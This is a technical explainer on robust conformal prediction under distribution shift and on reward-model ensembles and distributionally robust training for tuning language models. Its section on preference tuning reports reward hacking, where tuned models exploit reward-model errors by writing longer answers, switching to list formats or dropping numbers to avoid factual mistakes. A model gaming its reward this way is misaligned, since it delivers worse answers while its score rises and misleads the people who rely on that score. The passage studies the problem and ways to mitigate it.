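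Shift breaks the argument because the new score is no longer equally likely to take every rank. Suppose the sets contain the right label for 82% of standard X-rays but only 50% of bedside ones. If 5% of the X-rays at hospital A are bedside ones, coverage is 80%. If 40% are bedside ones at hospital B, coverage falls to 69%.

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested how shift affects coverage on nine regression data sets, with a target of 95%. They reweighted the test data along the direction in which the inputs varied most. Even under small shifts, the intervals' coverage often missed the target, sometimes by a wide margin.

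### Coverage for the calibration set actually drawn

The 80% is an average over all the calibration sets that hospital A might have collected, so the set it did collect may give lower coverage. This happens when at least 16 of the 19 scores lie below the true 80% quantile, the value that 80% of all scores at hospital A do not exceed. Each score has a 0.8 chance of lying below it, so the binomial distribution gives a 46% probability that coverage is below 80%. The probability that it is below 70% is 13%.

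More calibration data makes coverage shortfalls smaller but hardly less frequent. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 trials with a coverage target of 90%, each using 1,000 calibration images drawn from ImageNet. Coverage averaged 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the trials reached the target.

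A higher threshold can guarantee, with a chosen confidence over the draw of the calibration set, that coverage reaches its target. Long and colleagues call this stronger guarantee "two-level". Taking the 18th score instead of the 16th raises the threshold to 0.72 and lowers the chance that coverage falls short to 8%. The hospital can then be at least 90% confident that its sets cover at least 80% of patients, if the data do not shift.

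### When the change in the inputs is known

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) extends the method to covariate shift. It weights each calibration score by the likelihood ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). Score i gets probability wᵢ/(Σwⱼ + w), where w is the new patient's ratio. The remaining probability goes to a score of infinity, because the new patient's true score is unknown. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative probability reaches 0.8.

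In the earlier example, where the share of bedside X-rays rises from 5% to 40%, the ratios are 8 for bedside X-rays and 0.63 for standard ones. Suppose the calibration X-ray with a score of 0.72 is the only bedside one. For a new standard patient, the 17 lower scores have a total probability of 0.54, and including 0.72 raises it to 0.94, so the threshold is 0.72. For a new bedside patient, all 19 scores together reach only 0.71 because just one comes from a bedside X-ray. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the doctor gets both labels.

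*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) warns that weighting reduces the effective sample size and makes coverage more variable. The usual estimate of that size, (Σw)²/Σw², is 5.3 for these 19 X-rays.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) raises the level further to obtain a guarantee for the calibration set actually drawn, and extends the analysis to estimated ratios. In one example, the ratio is about 21 in a small region and 0.99 elsewhere. A bound based on the largest ratio treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller, although the usual estimate of effective sample size is only about a sixth below the actual size.

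The same weighting handles label shift, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. For covariate shift, *KMM-CP* (2026) states that every input possible in use must also be possible in the calibration data. A new scanner violates this condition if its images never occur at hospital A. Cauchois and colleagues note that the ratios used as weights are hard to estimate in high dimensions and that pure covariate shift is often no more plausible than other kinds of shift.

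### When only the amount of reweighting is known

Cauchois and colleagues replace the ratio with a limit r on the f-divergence between the two hospitals' distributions of images and labels. This also limits the divergence between their score distributions, so finding the worst case only requires choosing new weights for a list of scores.

Suppose a share b of hospital A's scores is at or below the threshold, and count each score above it as a loss of 1. These losses have a mean of 1 − b and a variance of b(1 − b), so the earlier chi-square formula, the mean plus √(r × variance), gives

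worst-case coverage = b − √(r × b(1 − b))

At r = 0.1, b has to be about 0.90 for a worst-case coverage of 80%. The method therefore uses the 18th of the 19 scores, 0.72, as the threshold. If the real divergence is 0.2, the guaranteed coverage falls to 77%, so a moderate error in the radius lowers the guarantee only slightly.

A radius of 0.1 allows the bedside share to rise from 5% to only about 12%. Allowing a rise to 40% requires a radius of 2.6 and a level of 0.986, and a finite threshold then requires at least 73 calibration scores. Weighted conformal prediction gave standard patients a finite threshold under the same shift because it used the direction of the change. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises f-divergence balls on similar grounds, because they do not distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the labels given the inputs.

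### When the scores themselves move

If a new scanner raises each X-ray's score by at most 0.05, every patient covered at a threshold of 0.52 with the old scanner is covered at 0.57 with the new one. Raising the threshold by the largest permitted change in score preserves coverage for every distribution of scores in an infinity-order Wasserstein ball.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow two changes at once. A share ρ of the probability may move anywhere, and the rest may move by at most ε. In the worst case, the adversary moves the free share above the threshold and raises every other score by ε:

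worst-case coverage at threshold t = (share of scores at or below t − ε) − ρ

The correction raises the quantile level by ρ and then adds ε to the score at that level. With ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the level becomes 0.85, which selects the 17th score, 0.61, and the threshold is 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66. The paper's finite-sample formula is slightly more conservative and uses the 18th score, which gives 0.77.

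| Assumption about hospital B | Correction | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 16th score | 0.52 |
| No shift, with 90% confidence for the set drawn | 18th score | 0.72 |
| Bedside share rises from 5% to 40% | Weighted scores | 0.72 for standard X-rays, infinite for bedside ones |
| Chi-square divergence of at most 0.1 | 18th score | 0.72 |
| Scores rise by at most 0.05 | 16th score + 0.05 | 0.57 |
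| 5% of scores change freely, the rest rise by at most 0.05 | 17th score + 0.05 | 0.66 |

The free share ρ also covers some concept shift, which the training methods above handle badly. If hospital B's radiologists label 5% of patients differently, at most 5% of the scores change, so ρ = 0.05 is enough regardless of which patients they are. But if ρ reaches the permitted error of 20%, the adversary can move 20% of the scores above any threshold, and only a prediction set containing every label can guarantee the promised coverage.

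The score's Lipschitz constant k converts a limit on how far images move into the required limit on how far scores move. Aolaritei and colleagues found the resulting bound too loose for deep networks and simply set k to 2.

The researchers tested the Lévy-Prokhorov method by adding noise to every test image of MNIST and ImageNet and changing up to 5% of the labels. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the changes grew, while the Lévy-Prokhorov method kept coverage at or above its 90% target. Its prediction sets were about as large as those from a chi-square ball on ImageNet and much smaller on MNIST. The researchers had created the shift themselves, so they could set ρ to the exact share of changed labels.

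Their test on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from WILDS, used a real shift to new camera locations. The smallest sets with 90% coverage contained about 7 of the 182 classes. The researchers found these sets by trying many values of ε and ρ and measuring coverage on the labelled test images, so the result shows that suitable values exist but not how to choose them in advance.

### Raising the level or adding a radius

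Even without shift, the calibration scores are only a sample. Long and colleagues compare two ways of allowing for this. Conformal prediction raises the quantile level and so uses a higher calibration score, while DRO keeps the level and adds a radius to the score at that level.

The simplest conformal correction comes from Hoeffding's inequality. To be 1 − β confident in the coverage with K calibration scores, it raises the level by √(ln(1/β)/(2K)). DRO adds the radius

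r = (1/m) × √(ln(2/β)/(2K))

where m is a lower bound on the probability density of the scores over their whole range. The DRO guarantee also covers every distribution within r of the observed scores.

A small increase in the level raises the threshold by that increase divided by the density of scores near it. DRO has to divide by m instead, which is never larger than this density, so as K grows, the certified radius always adds more than the conformal correction. The two thresholds have the same random error.

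With 19 scores, a target of 80% and β = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality requires a level of 1.05, which is impossible, so the threshold is infinite. If m = 0.5, the DRO radius is 0.56 and the threshold is 1.08. No score exceeds 1, so the set still contains every label. The exact binomial calculation used above gives a threshold of 0.72. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the exact calculation requires at least 29 scores and Hoeffding's inequality requires 170.

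In simulations with 1,000 scores from five known distributions, Long and colleagues chose each DRO radius so that it reached the required success rate on that distribution. With these radii, DRO appeared to do better than conformal prediction. Its threshold exceeded the true 90% quantile by 3% to 10%, compared with 4% to 22% for the conformal threshold. None of the five radii was the certified value. For two of the distributions, the formula for the certified radius gives no value because the density has no positive lower bound on an unbounded range.

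The conformal figures also come from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a loose correction. The exact calculation takes the 916th score, which would exceed the true quantile by only about 2% to 7%, less than the tuned DRO radius in all five cases. DRO therefore appears better because it is compared with the loose correction.

### Images, exam questions and driving

Long and colleagues then compared the methods on three tasks, with 1,000 calibration examples, a target of 90% and a required confidence of 90%. The first was ImageNet, with a 152-layer network. The second was MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, with the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The third was predicting a vehicle's position after six seconds, using a simple physical model that assumed constant speed and direction. The prediction set was a circle around the predicted position.

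The table gives the average set size and the percentage of trials that reached 90% coverage, without any shift.

| Method | ImageNet: labels | MMLU: options | Driving: radius of circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 1.8, 54.7% | 1.76, 55.7% | 24.0 m, 55.4% |
| Conformal, exact | 2.0, 90.4% | 1.84, 89.1% | 24.8 m, 89.0% |
| Conformal, Hoeffding | 2.7, 100% | 2.04, 100% | 26.8 m, 100% |
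| DRO, smaller radius | 2.3, 90.6% | 1.93, 88.7% | 24.9 m, 92.9% |
| DRO, larger radius | 3.0, 96.5% | 2.07, 95.5% | 26.9 m, 100% |

The exact conformal correction comes close to the required 90% coverage with the smallest sets. The DRO averages for ImageNet and MMLU exclude trials where the threshold exceeded 1 and every set contained all the labels. With the larger radius, this happened in 6% of trials on ImageNet and 16% on MMLU. Including those trials raises the ImageNet average from 3.0 labels to 63.1. Driving errors have no upper limit, so the DRO radius only enlarges the circle in that task.

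For the tests under shift, the researchers calibrated on clean ImageNet photographs and tested on ImageNet-C, the corrupted version. In the driving task, they calibrated on vehicles going straight and tested on turning vehicles. Moving from Boston to Singapore had barely changed the errors, so it would not have been a useful test.

The table gives the average coverage, the percentage of trials that reached 90%, and the set size. The image results are for the mildest level of motion blur, and their set sizes are medians.

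| Method | Blurred images | Turning vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 87.4%, 1.5%, 1.8 labels | 66.9%, 0%, 20.3 m |
| Wasserstein, conformal | 94.8%, 100%, 4.4 labels | 91.8%, 96.6%, 31.1 m |
| Wasserstein, DRO | 91.8%, 73.0%, 2.7 labels | 92.3%, 99.1%, 31.5 m |
| Lévy-Prokhorov, average coverage only | 90.7%, 74.5%, 2.5 labels | 90.5%, 65.7%, 30.2 m |
| Lévy-Prokhorov, conformal | 96.0%, 100%, 6.8 labels | 96.9%, 100%, 36.7 m |
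| Lévy-Prokhorov, DRO | 96.7%, 98.0%, 10.7 labels | 94.1%, 99.9%, 33.1 m |

The method of Aolaritei and colleagues guarantees only average coverage. It met its target in both tests, but coverage fell short in many individual trials. Adding Hoeffding's correction fixed this but made the sets larger. The DRO version returned all 1,000 labels in 34% of the trials on blurred images, but for turning vehicles it needed a smaller circle than the conformal version did.

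Long and colleagues chose the Lévy-Prokhorov limits for the images so that the average-coverage method would reach 90% at the mildest level of corruption, so its success at that level is partly a result of this choice. These limits were too small for stronger corruption. Under Gaussian noise, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the strongest. Under noise, blur and fog, the Lévy-Prokhorov conformal method met its coverage guarantee at the two mildest of five levels, then gradually fell below it. The DRO version's coverage declined more slowly, but only because it often returned every label.

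The Wasserstein result for driving was also partly luck. The guarantee applies only if turning raises errors by at most 8 metres, but the 90th percentile rose by 9.5 metres, from 20.2 to 29.7, so the real shift was outside the ball. Coverage still reached its target because the allowance for sampling error made up the difference.

### Robust networks and robust sets

A conformal guarantee holds for any score, so the score can come from an ensemble or an adversarially trained network, but the choice affects the size of the prediction sets. If a network's score changes slowly with the image, the same change of scanner requires a smaller addition to the threshold. Adversarial training might therefore produce smaller sets, if this benefit outweighs the effect of the network's lower confidence on clean images. The image experiments of Aolaritei, Long and their colleagues used single pretrained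 networks, so they do not test this.

Aolaritei and colleagues describe an earlier method by Gendler and co-authors that makes the score itself robust through randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over random noise. The method keeps its coverage under attacks within a fixed Euclidean distance. Aolaritei and colleagues note that such methods tend to produce overly large sets, although later work has reduced this problem.

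Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, reduce the shift in the scores during training. They bound the loss of coverage by a Wasserstein distance, which they split into parts due to covariate shift and concept shift. Importance weights reduce the first part, and a penalty on the network's internal representation reduces the second. On six data sets, the method reduced the gap between actual and promised coverage to 3.2%, and its sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case approach. Its coverage is only approximate, however, so a user who needs at least 90% may not get it.

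### Choosing the limit on the shift

Every robust method above needs information that an unlabelled stream of new X-rays cannot fully supply. The limit assumed for the shift also determines how large the prediction sets become. For blurred images, the median set grew from 1.8 labels to between 2.5 and 10.7. Set size also depends on how the limit is divided between the permitted movement and the free share. ImageNet scores cannot exceed 1, and the thresholds were already close to 1, so set size rose steeply with the permitted movement but only gently with the free share. For driving errors, the two were interchangeable.

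Cauchois and colleagues estimate the limit from the calibration data. They look for regions of the input space that hold at least a chosen share of the examples and have unusually high scores. They then raise the threshold until the sets reach their target coverage in nearly all such regions, and convert the result into a radius. A simpler version uses linear regression to find the direction in which scores rise fastest. The approach gives reasonable protection if hospital B receives more of the patients whose cases were already difficult at hospital A, but it cannot measure the effect of a scanner that hospital A never used. The researchers describe it as well motivated but heuristic.

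Hospital B could estimate the shift in the scores directly from its own labelled X-rays. Each X-ray has only one score, so this estimate avoids the curse of dimensionality that affects distances between images. But hospital B could also use those X-rays for ordinary conformal prediction, which needs no assumption about hospital A. With 99 X-rays and a target of 80%, the coverage would have a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points.

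Robust sets are therefore most useful before such labels arrive, when the limit must be set from experience with earlier hospitals or scanners. Long and colleagues list estimating this limit, while allowing for error in the estimate, as an open problem.

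## Do ensembles and worst-case objectives help when tuning language models?

Ensembles of reward models make preference tuning more reliable, but they fail when every member makes the same mistake. Tuning language models of up to 8 billion parameters with DRO has helped neglected groups and raised some benchmark scores.

Preference tuning adapts a language model to human judgements. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the reward model minimises the average of

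−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. A penalty on its KL divergence from the untuned model discourages large changes.

### How tuning creates its own shift

The reward model learns from a fixed set of answers. As tuning proceeds, the language model produces answers unlike these, so the reward model's inputs change while human preferences stay the same. This covariate shift is unusually harmful because tuning favours answers that the reward model scores too highly. Reward hacking, also called overoptimisation, occurs when the score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls.

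The same problem arises in best-of-n selection, which involves no further training. The language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose 16 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error of the highest-scoring answer is then 1.77 on average. Averaging five reward models with independent errors cuts this to 0.79. If half of the error variance is common to all five, the error falls only to 1.37.

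### Combining the scores

Suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.3, and answer B scores of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.3. The choice between A and B depends on how the ensemble combines them:

| Combined score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Median | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.10 | 1.20 |

A ranks higher by mean and median score, but B ranks higher by minimum score. With a variance penalty, B ranks higher if the penalty's weight is above 1/3. Taking the minimum is a worst-case objective over reward models instead of data, because no weighted average of the three scores can be below the lowest score.

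Taking the minimum makes sense only if the reward models share a zero point. The training loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 2 to both of the last model's scores would change neither its loss nor its preference for B. But the minimum would become 1.9 for A and 1.1 for B, so the ensemble would now choose A. To address this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues add a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023).

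### A simulation with known true rewards

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label pairs of answers. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on these labels. The members of an ensemble shared a pretrained network and differed only in the random initialisation of their output layer and the order of the data. The language model they tuned had 1.4 billion parameters. Because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time, the researchers also ran the experiment with 25% of the labels reversed.

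In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the true reward by up to about 30% over single models. With reversed labels, the gain was up to about 75%. Averaging the models' rewards still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not.

In reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a KL penalty. A KL weight of 0.01 was enough and did not notably reduce performance. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which lowered performance significantly.

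Disagreement among the ensemble's members helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold during tuning on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Tuning on the mean evidently exploited individual models that overrated an answer.

The simulation may overstate the benefit of ensembles, because randomly reversed labels do not lead all members to learn the same false preference. Human annotators can share a bias, for example towards longer answers, that every member could learn.

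### A harder test with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models for three tasks. Two used human preference data, one for summarising Reddit posts and the other for answering as a helpful assistant. The third rewarded summaries for agreeing with their source. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), then fine-tuned each network five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

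On familiar data, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. They disagreed far more about the answers that tuning favours. On both human-preference tasks, two models with different pretraining picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often and scored each other's choices too highly, and this gap remained in the largest models.

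Members with separate pretraining therefore make a better ensemble. In best-of-n selection on the Reddit task, the table shows how often the chosen summary beat one from the untuned model, according to a larger reward model:

| Reward model with 3 billion parameters | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble of five, shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble of five, separate pretraining | 90.0% |

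The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, so it may share the ensemble's errors. A separate language model that had not seen those data also rated the ensembles higher, but its ratings showed more reward hacking in reinforcement learning than the judge's did.

The two studies have conflicting results on worst-case scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum score did worse overall, while the mean was usually the best or close to it. Cautious scores did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on the Reddit task. They probably help when individual reward models are unreliable, as with small networks or many wrong labels.

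### Why shared errors remain

Reward hacking persisted even when the ensemble members were pretrained separately. About 8% of the answers in the assistant data used a list format, but after tuning, about half did, both with the ensemble and with three of its members. Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In the factuality task, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, leaving fewer claims to get wrong.

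Using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models cannot fix a preference that all the models share. Suppose five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every extra 100 characters. The lowest score still rises by 0.8 points per 100 characters, so tuning still favours longer answers. Subtracting half the variance from the mean score does eventually stop the score from rising, because the variance increases with the square of the extra length, but only after 5,000 extra characters.

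Ensembles have the same weakness here as with the printed marker on X-rays. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Ensembles that save compute by sharing more of the network may make this worse. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one 1.3-billion-parameter network with three output layers reached a true reward similar to that of three full reward models. The comparison did not include separately pretrained models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites work in which adding small trainable modules for each member prevented reward hacking better than separate output layers alone.

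### Worst-case training over groups of people

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Write π(y) for the probability that the tuned model gives answer y, and π₀(y) for the untuned model's probability. The loss is

−log σ(βh), where h = log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))

The constant β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. If tuning doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, h is log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. DPO minimises the average of this loss over a fixed data set, so DRO can replace the average with a worst case.

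*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO to the DPO loss, with groups such as people from different countries. The algorithm updates the group weights as in ordinary group DRO, but it draws one comparison at a time and scales up the loss for small groups because they are drawn less often. If the loss is convex, as when training changes only the last layer, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

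The prompt identifies the group, so the model can learn a different answer for each group. Without this information, the model would have to compromise between two groups that always want opposite answers. Whatever the groups' sizes, the worst-group loss would be lowest at h = 0, where tuning favours neither answer.

The researchers tuned Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They replaced the DPO loss, which can push preferences towards certainty, with a squared loss. Averaged over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy in the worst group than the ordinary version. The paper shows the size of the gain only in plots. The researchers tested on the same five countries they trained on, so the results cover a change in the countries' proportions but not a new country.

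Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult, and that it can lower average performance. In a simulation with groups of equal size but different preferences, the method still reduced the worst-group loss, whereas weighting groups by size had no effect.

### Worst-case training without groups

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, need no group labels. They place either a KL ball or a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of prompts, answer pairs and preferences, and approximate the worst case in each:

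- For the KL ball, they weight each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/τ), where τ is a fixed temperature.
- For the Wasserstein ball, they add the radius times the root mean square of the loss gradient with respect to the input. This is the approximation that Bai and colleagues used for attacks with a shared budget.

Both approximations have drawbacks. At τ = 0.005, one of the settings tested, a comparison gets about 22,000 times the weight of one whose loss is 0.05 lower. Training then depends on the few comparisons with the highest losses, some of which may be mislabelled. The theory behind the Wasserstein version assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it does not cover a fixed shift in preferences. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the transport cost may not reflect which texts people consider similar.

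For log-linear models, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the learned weights shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data, rather than 4 times as much. They leave open whether a better analysis could prove the n^(−1/2) rate.

They tested two shifts in preferences. In the first, they tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a reward that combined fear and anger but mostly favoured fear, then moved the test reward towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the training mix but got worse as the mix changed, while both robust versions stayed stable. In the second, they tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, and scored it on five measures, three of which were not used in training. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five. The paper shows these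 gains in plots.

It gives exact figures for standard benchmarks, shown here in per cent. Each model learned from comparisons scored by a single reward model.

| Model and method | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, DPO | 48 | 8 | 35 | 17 |
| 1 billion, KL | 56 | 8 | 32 | 18 |
| 1 billion, Wasserstein | 52 | 9 | 34 | 19 |
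| 3 billion, DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 | 30 |
| 3 billion, KL | 74 | 19 | 35 | 32 |
| 3 billion, Wasserstein | 62 | 6 | 36 | 30 |
| 8 billion, DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 | 33 |
| 8 billion, KL | 75 | 22 | 36 | 37 |

The KL version follows instructions much better, but the largest model lost 8 points on multistep reasoning. On the other two benchmarks, every result in these rows is within 2 points of DPO.

The gains in mathematics are hard to interpret. After ordinary DPO, the largest model scored 3%, below the smallest model's 8%, so DPO may have damaged its ability or the format of its answers. The main comparison leaves out the untuned models, so it doesn't show whether the KL version taught the model more or did less damage. These benchmarks also measure ability more than changes in people's preferences.

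### Group DRO for reasoning

Language models can also learn from problems whose answers a program can check. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing them. With four answers per problem, a problem that the model solves half the time has an 88% chance of producing both right and wrong answers, compared with 19% for a problem that it solves 5% of the time.

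*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups problems by the model's recent success rate, so the groups need no labels and change as the model improves. The paper tests two methods separately. One uses a soft version of the worst-group objective to give more weight to groups with a high average loss. The other gives noisier groups more attempts while keeping the average number fixed. The best number of attempts is proportional to the square root of the variance, so a group with four times the variance gets twice as many.

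The measure is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts. The table gives the relative gain over GRPO for three sizes of the Qwen3 base model:

| Method | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on high-loss groups | 9.7% | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| More attempts on noisy groups | 10.6% | 10.6% | 9.2% |

A relative gain of 10% would raise a success rate of 50% to 55%. The gains are similar at all three model sizes, but they measure mathematical ability, not robustness to a specified shift. During training, the method shifted weight to problems at the limit of the model's ability, so it may work mainly by choosing more useful problems.

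### Would combining the two methods help?

Coste and colleagues come closest to separating the benefit of an ensemble from that of a worst-case objective. Their results with the ensemble's mean score show the benefit of an ensemble, and their results with its minimum score show what a worst-case objective adds. But their worst case is taken over reward models, not distributions of data. Ramesh, Xu, Panaganti and their colleagues use DRO to train single language models, so their experiments do not measure the benefit of an ensemble. A direct test would compare ordinary and DRO-trained reward models, individually and in ensembles.

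Model size is another limitation. The ensemble experiments above used reward models with at most 3 billion parameters, and the DRO experiments used language models with at most 8 billion. Ensembles still helped when Coste and colleagues used reward models about as large as the language model, but those reward models had only 1.3 billion parameters. These experiments don't establish how much the methods would help the largest models of 2026.

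### Calibration under shift

Calibration has also been studied in larger and more recent models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan, Bien and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A shift towards harder questions would therefore tend to increase overconfidence.

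Temperature scaling again corrects only part of the overconfidence. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that DPO-tuned models were clearly overconfident on shifted data when their confidence was medium or high. Temperature scaling left the most confident answers overconfident, while the paper's training method brought confidence close to accuracy.

A method that is well calibrated on familiar data may not stay so on new data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates confidence from agreement between a model's answers. When the language of the questions changed, this method had an ECE of 0.08 and a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.14 and 0.17 for raw token probabilities. Another version, which relied on token probabilities, was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities when moved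 between sets of mathematics problems.

*CALIBER* (2026) trains models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence before and after reasoning. It trained them on mathematics and tested them on science and general-knowledge questions. Calibration improved on two of the three test sets, but clear errors remained. The paper treats the third, a set of short factual questions, as a more extreme shift. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its method stayed well calibrated when an 8-billion-parameter model moved from easy science questions to other question sets.

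*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) adds distracting text to the prompt and lowers the model's confidence if its answer or uncertainty changes. This reduced average ECE from 23% to 7% across six language models and seven classification tasks. Qin and colleagues similarly used an image's vulnerability to attack as a sign that a prediction deserved less confidence. CaliDist would not detect a misleading pattern that the model follows with or without distractions.

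*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) constructs prediction sets by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new prompt. This weighting made coverage on MMLU more reliable under distribution shift.
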